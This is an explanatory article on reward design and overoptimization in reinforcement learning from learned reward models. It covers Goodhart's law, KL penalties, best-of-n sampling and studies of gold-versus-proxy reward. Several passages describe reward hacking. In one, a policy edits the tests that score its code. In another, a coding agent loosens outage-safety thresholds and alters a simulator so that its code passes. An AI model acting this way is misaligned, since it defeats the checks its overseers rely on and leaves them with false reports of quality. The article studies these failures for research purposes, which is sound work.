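# Reward design and overoptimization in reinforcement learning with learned reward models

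## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to turn language models into useful assistants, but no rule can distinguish a good summary or a helpful answer from a poor one. They use a substitute, often a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Training then raises the substitute's score, and the problem of reward design is whether true quality rises too, and for how long.

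The system being trained is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In the general theory, an agent passes through a long series of states, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Work on language models mostly uses a simpler setup in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and each prompt is treated separately (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians).

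### One training step

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In each training step, the policy receives a batch of posts and writes a summary of each, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reward model then gives each complete summary a single score, and the update algorithm uses these scores to adjust the policy's parameters before the next batch. Because individual tokens are not scored, the algorithm has to distribute each summary's score across all its tokens.

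A reinforcement learning algorithm can use rewards to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected from that state. The algorithm then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The Reddit work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO samples a batch of behaviour and trains on it several times. Once an action's probability has moved in the favourable direction by more than a set fraction (20% in one suggested setting), moving it further doesn't increase the training objective. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected reward, which serves as the baseline for the advantage.

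The value function is often about as large as the policy, so training it takes substantial memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the developer DeepSeek, uses a method without a value function, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in that work) and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update except through any penalty term.

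Both algorithms run the same arithmetic whichever scorer supplies the reward and whatever that reward measures, which is why the choice of scorer matters so much.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People find it hard to score a response numerically, and often hard to write an ideal one, but much easier to pick the better of two. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that uses such comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and indicates which is better. The method fits a reward function to many of these choices and uses it to train the agent.

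To get from choices to scores, researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and ties the chance that a person prefers A to B to the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Chess ratings work in the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

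If a reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap between them is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs in a dataset, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of more than 64,000. If three in four annotators prefer A, the loss on that pair is smallest when the gap is log 3, about 1.10.

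In practice, the reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. The formula uses only differences between these scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Researchers therefore choose the zero point by convention; the Reddit team, for example, shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that when two groups of people want different things, a model fitted this way can give biased scores for the population it should serve.

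### Judges, rules and safety signals

A language model prompted to compare or score responses, called a judge, can replace human annotators. Developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In Constitutional AI, an early example, a model produces two candidate responses and an AI evaluator picks one using a set of written principles. Developers can use these picks to train a reward model, just as they would use human picks, or to train the policy directly. This costs far less than human labelling, but the policy then optimizes the judge's preferences, and someone has to check separately how closely those match human preferences.

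Some tasks can be scored automatically, without human judgment. These environment rewards include scores for reaching a goal or writing a program that passes its tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule for mathematics, a reward of 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a rule has little or none of the noise of human labels. However, it can be sparse, meaning that most attempts earn zero, and it measures only what the checker tests. Checking the final answer, for example, doesn't measure tone or safety. A learned reward can also be based on a rule. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on data labelled by the correctness of answers, and GRPO then optimized the learned score.

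An action may complete the task and still do damage. A designer can subtract the damage from the task reward or treat it as a separate safety signal with its own limit. Subtracting it means that a large enough task reward can outweigh any amount of harm, a trade-off that a separate limit does not allow. Liu and colleagues mention recent work that takes the separate-limit approach, seeking to keep harmful responses below a target threshold, with a stated level of confidence, while preserving helpfulness.

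### Proxy, gold and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, whatever its source. The true reward is what the designers want, and usually nobody can observe it in full. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies to every proxy.

Measuring the damage requires a third score. Human judgement would be the natural choice, but collecting enough of it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy models on those labels and optimized policies against the proxies, and could check the gold score at any point. A gold reward here is a more trusted score that stands in for the true reward in an experiment.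 It is still a model's output, so people may not like the responses of a policy that scores well on it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that true reward is an idealization, and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To compare amounts of optimization one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting policy. For a prompt x,

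KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the starting policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. It is not symmetric, so exchanging the two policies in this example gives a different value, 0.51 nats.

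Most training on learned rewards puts this quantity into the objective. The policy should maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy varied, so that it does not collapse onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained, where its scores deserve more trust.

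*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by e², about 7.4. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A point that the reward model gives by mistake has the same effect as one the response deserved, so a low β amplifies errors as much as quality.

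Implementations differ in where they put the penalty, and some omit it. The standard PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO as first published adds it to the loss, with a β of 0.04. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains a model to use tools in mathematics with rewards from a rule-based checker and no penalty. PPO's limit on each update does not replace the penalty, because it only restricts the distance from the most recent policy, and many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

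### Best-of-n

One can also optimize a proxy without training anything. Draw n responses from the starting policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This is best-of-n sampling. The result behaves like a new policy, and papers commonly give its distance from the starting policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by replacing each response's score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n under the same density, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with n, from 0.19 nats at n = 2 to 1.8 at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000, and about 10 at n = 60,000.

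The argument assumes that no response turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a policy has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most make the good output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close to exact for long responses, each of which has a tiny probability, so long as n is not too large, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers. The figure is therefore best treated as a nominal KL.

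### Weights, samples and prompts

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, while best-of-n changes which samples are kept. Wahi adds a third method, in which a person or an automatic search rewrites the instructions, examples or memory in the prompt and keeps the versions that score higher. The same fault in a scorer can affect all three. If the scorer gives points for length without properly checking correctness, weight updates can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordier candidates, and prompt search can settle on an added instruction to elaborate.

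In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples caps the divergence from the original model, and in training, a penalty can restrain changes to the weights. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, because one added line can greatly change a model's behaviour. But anyone can read the added line, which is not true of a change to billions of parameters.

### Overoptimization, overfitting and reward hacking

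Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising and begins to fall. Suppose a scorer gives higher rewards to longer answers, and a policy starts out with answers that are too short. At first, training against this scorer makes the answers fuller, which helps readers. Once the answers are full enough, further training adds padding, so the proxy reward keeps rising while readers like the answers less.

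Overfitting is a different failure from overoptimization. An overfitted policy would score well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, even with the same scorer, but the padded answers score well on new prompts too. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that overfitting involves one metric on two sets of data, whereas in overoptimization the policy gets better at a proxy that doesn't quite measure the right thing. More training prompts would help with overfitting but wouldn't reduce the padding. Overfitting can still contribute to overoptimization, because a reward model that overfits its comparisons is a worse proxy for any policy trained on it.

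Reward hacking, the broadest of the three terms, covers any gain in proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, with or without a rise and fall. If the first answers had already been complete enough, padding them would have been reward hacking from the first step, even if readers skipped the padding and were no worse off.

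## Why selecting on an imperfect reward loses true value

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Marilyn Strathern supplied the better-known wording about measures and targets in 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of a rat bounty in French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities paid for tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

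*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is selection for the noise in a score. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization reaches cases where the score no longer tracks the goal. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by changing something that does not produce the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with other aims corrupts the score. Regressional Goodhart is the place to start, because every imperfect proxy has some noise.

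### Selecting on noise

Suppose each response's proxy reward U is its true reward V plus an independent error Z, and that V and Z both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. A response with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably also had a lucky Z. Among responses with proxy reward u, the average true reward is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z)),

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. Gao and colleagues use this formula to relate gold and proxy rewards. To derive it, call the fraction b. Because Z is independent of V, the covariance of V and U is Var(V), which makes the covariance of V − bU and U exactly zero. For jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence, so the average of V − bU is E[V] − bE[U] whatever the value of U. Adding bu back gives the formula.

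Suppose V and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, so that b is one half, and we use best-of-100 sampling. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the winner's proxy reward averages 3.55. On average, half of that comes from the noise Z, so the expected true reward is 1.77. Selecting directly on true reward would have gained 2.51 at the same nominal KL of about 3.6 nats, so the noise reduces the gain by 29%.

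The winner's score also overstates its quality by 1.77. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to be worse than estimated. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Here the correction is to halve every score, which corrects the estimates but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n still keeps the same response. The choice changes only if some scores are noisier than others and the correction shrinks those more.

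*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* goes further and concludes that even weak optimization of a measure makes missing the target more likely. In the example above, the true reward keeps rising as n grows, even though the gap between proxy and true reward widens. The fraction b can get very small but can't be negative, so even if the noise has nine times the variance of the true reward, best-of-100 still raises the true reward by 0.79.

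If the error correlates with true reward and everything is still normally distributed, the relationship between proxy and true reward remains a straight line, so true reward can't rise and then fall. If the correlation is negative enough, the line slopes downwards and true reward falls from the first step. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall, and they infer that either the noise breaks the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is at work.

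If the reward model's error is independent of true quality, a better response is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach a given score. Best-of-n sampling therefore can't lower average true reward below the starting policy's, even if the error isn't normally distributed. Average true reward can fall below that level only if the error depends on quality.

### Errors that depend on the response

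In extremal Goodhart, the reward model's errors depend on how far a response lies from those the model was fitted to. Suppose a feature x of a response contributes x − x²/20 to true reward, and the starting policy's responses all have x between 0 and 2. Over that range the squared term removes at most 10%, so a reward model fitted to these responses could learn a reward of x and still predict people's choices well. If training then increases x, the learned reward keeps rising, while true reward peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to 0 at 20, and falls to −15 at 30.

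Manheim and Garrabrant call this case model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the learned relationship is correct in the observed range but a different one holds beyond some boundary. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low at wind speeds above those it was built for. In both cases, a reward model's high agreement with human choices on the starting policy's responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on responses that appear only later in training. This argument assumes that optimization reaches the region where the learned relationship fails, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

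Causal Goodhart can occur even when responses resemble those the reward model was trained on. Two tests may correlate because both reflect a student's ability. Manheim and Garrabrant note that if a teacher then drills test-taking technique, the scores can rise while the correlation between them weakens. Similarly, if accurate answers in a preference dataset tended to cite sources, a policy could learn to add citations and earn higher reward-model scores without becoming more accurate.

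Their definition of causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Reinforcement learning can change how the policy generates responses, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, so if it selects for a misleading correlate, the problem counts as regressional or extremal. Causal Goodhart also doesn't guarantee a decline in true reward. Extra citations alone don't change accuracy, and true reward falls only if adding them does harm, for example because the policy invents them or drops part of the explanation to make room.

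The adversarial form involves a second agent. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The bounty gave people a reason to corrupt the count of dead cobras. A policy that edits the tests that score its code is a similar case if the policy counts as an agent and the reward as its incentive. If the policy instead counts as part of the designer's optimization, the same act is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which they place under causal Goodhart. Under either label, a scorer that judges ordinary work accurately offers no protection once the policy can set the score.

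### Rare, very large errors

Independent noise can also produce a decline if its distribution is far enough from normal. Keep V as before, but suppose the error is zero for 999 responses in 1,000. The remaining response gets a bonus between 100 and 1,000, drawn at random and unrelated to its quality. Best-of-n then gives these average true rewards:

| Responses drawn | Nominal KL (nats) | True reward with normal noise | True reward with rare bonuses |
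|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With ten draws, a bonus hardly ever appears, and the proxy is almost perfect. With 10,000 draws, about ten responses receive bonuses, and the one with the largest bonus wins. Because the bonuses are independent of true reward, the winner is on average no better than a random response, so true reward returns to its starting level but goes no lower. A test on small samples would have favoured this scorer, even though it fails completely on large ones.

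El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which of these happens depends largely on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can prevent this loss of true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws are an example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed. The paper's first theorem is that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily small.

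The construction takes the responses that score above some high value t and gives them a total probability of c/t. This raises the average reward by at least about c, at a cost in KL of roughly

(c/t) × log(1 / starting probability of a score above t).

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases. Suppose the starting probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and the new policy raises it to 10/t. With t at 1,000, responses that used to appear once in a billion draws now have a 1% chance. The average reward rises by more than 10, and the KL is about 0.15 nats. With t at 100,000, the KL is about 0.002 nats. If rewards were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL of at least 50 nats.

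If true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can't have gained much of it. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this result, in which a policy has arbitrarily high proxy reward but true reward no better than at the start. This part of their argument doesn't depend on error and quality being independent, but it proves only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, because it reinforces responses that the policy actually samples, and a policy will rarely sample a response with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think that training under an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which leaves room for true reward to grow.

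They also prove a reassuring result, which does need independence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty β goes to zero. The reason is that the exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(Z/β). With V and Z independent, the second factor changes the distribution of the errors and leaves that of true reward alone. The policy gets exactly the true reward that it would have got from optimizing V directly at the same β, and pays for the errors only in extra KL. (The error's tail has to be thinner than every exponential for this to work at every β. With an exactly exponential tail, the objective has no finite maximum once β is small enough.)

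### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

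Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that other researchers had developed for attacking chat models. The best sequence they found was very improbable, so a policy using it 1% of the time would incur about 13 nats of KL, and it would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem requires enormous gains in reward for very little KL.

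This is only moderate evidence that those two models were light-tailed, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the researchers measured the tail of the reward and inferred the tail of the error from it. Newer reward models could differ.

The finding doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. With light tails and errors independent of quality, true reward should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reward model errors depend on quality, but they say that better searches might find heavy tails or that OpenAI's models might have had them.

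One of the paper's examples shows how little the error needs to depend on true reward for selection to fail. True reward is normal with variance 1. The error is zero for any response with a true reward outside the range −1 to 1, and normal with standard deviation 2 inside it. The score is right on average at every level of true reward, so checking the reward model for bias would not reveal the problem. But a response with a true reward of at least 10 turns up about once in 10²³ draws, while a middling response with enough luck to score at least 10 turns up about once in two million. Selecting for very high scores therefore selects middling responses. The paper gives their limiting true reward as 0. The correct limit is 1, because the better responses within the noisy range still clear a high threshold more easily. Either way, true reward stays bounded, whereas with independent errors of the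 same size it would grow indefinitely.

### Unhackable proxies

Is there any proxy that one could optimize without knowing its errors? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

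J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each cleaned room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it earns a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

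The first proxy is safe only if the robot can't randomize its choices. If it can, one possible policy is to clean only the attic, with certainty, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another is to clean the kitchen with certainty and the attic with probability 0.9, for an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the expected proxy reward by 0.1 but lowers the expected true reward by 0.9.

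Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that in every such environment, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all randomized policies only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other, and the set of randomized policies contains pairs that differ by such a step. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because it still contains such pairs. With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Language models sample their words at random, which makes them randomized policies, so the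 negative result is the relevant one for them.

The definition is strict because one pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss in true reward and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. A proxy with independent normal noise is hackable, yet best-of-n on it always improves true reward on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their recommendation that developers should not treat learned rewards as safe to optimize follows from the theorem only in the sense that safety is not guaranteed.

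*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when the optimized policy has lower true reward than the base policy. This excludes harmless reversals, but it also excludes a policy that gains a lot of true reward and then loses most of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization by the decline itself, so that term covers such a policy. In the polynomial example, with a base policy at x = 0, overoptimization starts at x = 10 and hacking in the looser sense starts at x = 20.

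### A geometric account of the rise and fall

Linearity also explains why true reward often improves before it declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces and deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy further in that direction gets more of that reward.

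Suppose a writer can spend up to three hours on a piece, with x hours for checking and y hours for polishing. True reward is x and the proxy is x + 2y, so their gradients are 63 degrees apart. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 1, steepest ascent on the proxy adds two hours of polishing for each hour of checking. It reaches the three-hour limit at x = 1 and y = 2, where true reward has doubled. After that, the proxy can increase only if the writer replaces checking with polishing, so the ascent follows the limit to x = 0 and y = 3. There the proxy reaches its maximum of 6, while true reward has fallen to 0, below its starting value of 0.5.

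The decline in this example comes entirely from the limit, since nothing in it is noisy or unfamiliar and the proxy gives checking positive weight throughout. More generally, if the angle between the two rewards is under 90 degrees and the route starts inside the solid, its first stretch must raise true reward. The route turns each time it meets a new face, and after a turn it may lower true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the proxy gain per unit of movement shrinks along the route, which makes a harmful turn more likely the longer optimization continues.

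One study tested whether optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. It used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with at most 512 states. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second, randomly chosen reward function. True reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect doesn't require a specially built example. The percentage depends on how the researchers blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often the effect occurs in deployed systems.

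The account applies only loosely to language models. It assumes that training roughly follows the steepest route, but a neural network can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately. The angle also counts errors on gibberish that no policy would write, so a reward model could be far from the true reward by this measure and still be useful. One can derive a safe stopping point from a known upper limit on the angle, but for a learned reward someone has to estimate that limit.

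### How much a designer would have to specify

The most harm the writer in that example could do was waste three hours. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a much more capable agent, which knows its environment and fully maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

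Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained policy with an untrained reward function. A robot with an untrained network for a policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world into whatever scores well, and almost none of those arrangements would suit people. They assume that the value is close to zero in the second case and well above that in the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

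Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance of a capable agent bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that succeeds with probability V† and one that succeeds with a probability close to zero. This second probability is set by the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward.

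A simplified version shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p boxes. The environment opens one box, and the agent picks the outcome in it that the proxy scores highest. The designer doesn't know which box will open, so the top-scoring outcome has to be safe in most of them. Getting each box right takes some information, so the total needed grows in proportion to 1/p. If V† is 0.5, the near-zero probability is 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 billion bits.

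That much data would fit on a memory card, but a human comparison supplies at most one bit, and the Reddit summarization dataset had only about 64,000 comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But their formula depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If many outcomes are safe, picking one out takes few bits, even if describing it fully would take terabytes.

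The result depends most on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Real preferences have far more structure. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, with p now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little because outcomes in a group should be about equally attainable, so if one is out of reach, the rest are too. That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent can nearly always reach some outcome in which things continue much as they are, and if people value those outcomes alike, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

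The model more persuasively explains why patching fails. In one of its examples, a utility company rewards a coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both exploits once it had thought of them, but it would also have to think of the other possible exploits, and a more capable agent has more available.

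Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They add a KL term that keeps the agent close to harmless, uninformed behaviour, much as the usual penalty keeps a language model close to its starting policy. Under mild conditions, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure together do better than that behaviour. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will work, and it doesn't give the size of the gain or the point at which pressure becomes too much.

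## Measured curves of overoptimization

Finding the point at which more optimization starts to do harm requires measuring true reward, or a stand-in for it, repeatedly during optimization. Gao and colleagues did the first extensive study of this kind on language models, using their gold model as the stand-in.

### The gold-model experiment

The experiment used the prompts and training recipe of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The main starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human demonstrations. It generated pairs of responses, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the 100,000 labels for validation and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies because those did barely better than chance.

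They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO, recording the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and ten samples, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. By 30,000 samples, the gold score had recovered. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

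### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. This β is not the price of KL in the penalized objective. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the decline sets in.

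The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1). The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β for best-of-n, where the KL is four times its value at the peak, and at d = exp(α/β) for reinforcement learning, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

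As an example with invented coefficients, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples. It falls to 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and losing the whole gain would take around 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.6 and β is again 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.48 when d = e² (about 55 nats), and the gain is gone at about 400 nats. Training can reach such distances, so a complete loss is a more practical worry there than in best-of-n.

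The exponential also makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to locate. If β is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the best-of-n peak moves from 6 to 11 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 55 to 403 nats. A modest error in the fitted coefficients can therefore put the predicted stopping point far from the true peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. The test covered a limited range, since sixty times as many samples extend d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula had no such test because they chose it after seeing all the data. It is also wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new version extrapolated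 worse. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which grew roughly in proportion to d at high KL.

There is some theory behind the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, considered the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and worked out the gain in human-rated quality when the KL is small. It is approximately

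A × √KL + B × KL,

which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A in the place of α and B in the place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human scores, times the standard deviation of the human scores. With a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.7 gives an A of about 1. B depends on something the correlation leaves out, namely how good the responses with unusually high or low proxy scores are. Two reward models can therefore agree equally well with people on average and still have different curves.

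Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gain on held-out items. Their predictions were more accurate with both A and B than with A alone. However, they tested KL values only up to 0.10 nats, below even the nominal 0.19 nats of best-of-2. Their human data support the shape of the curve at its start but don't show where it peaks. They also trained a model in a small experiment, and it gained about half as much as the idealized solution at the same KL.

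### Reward model size, data and policy size

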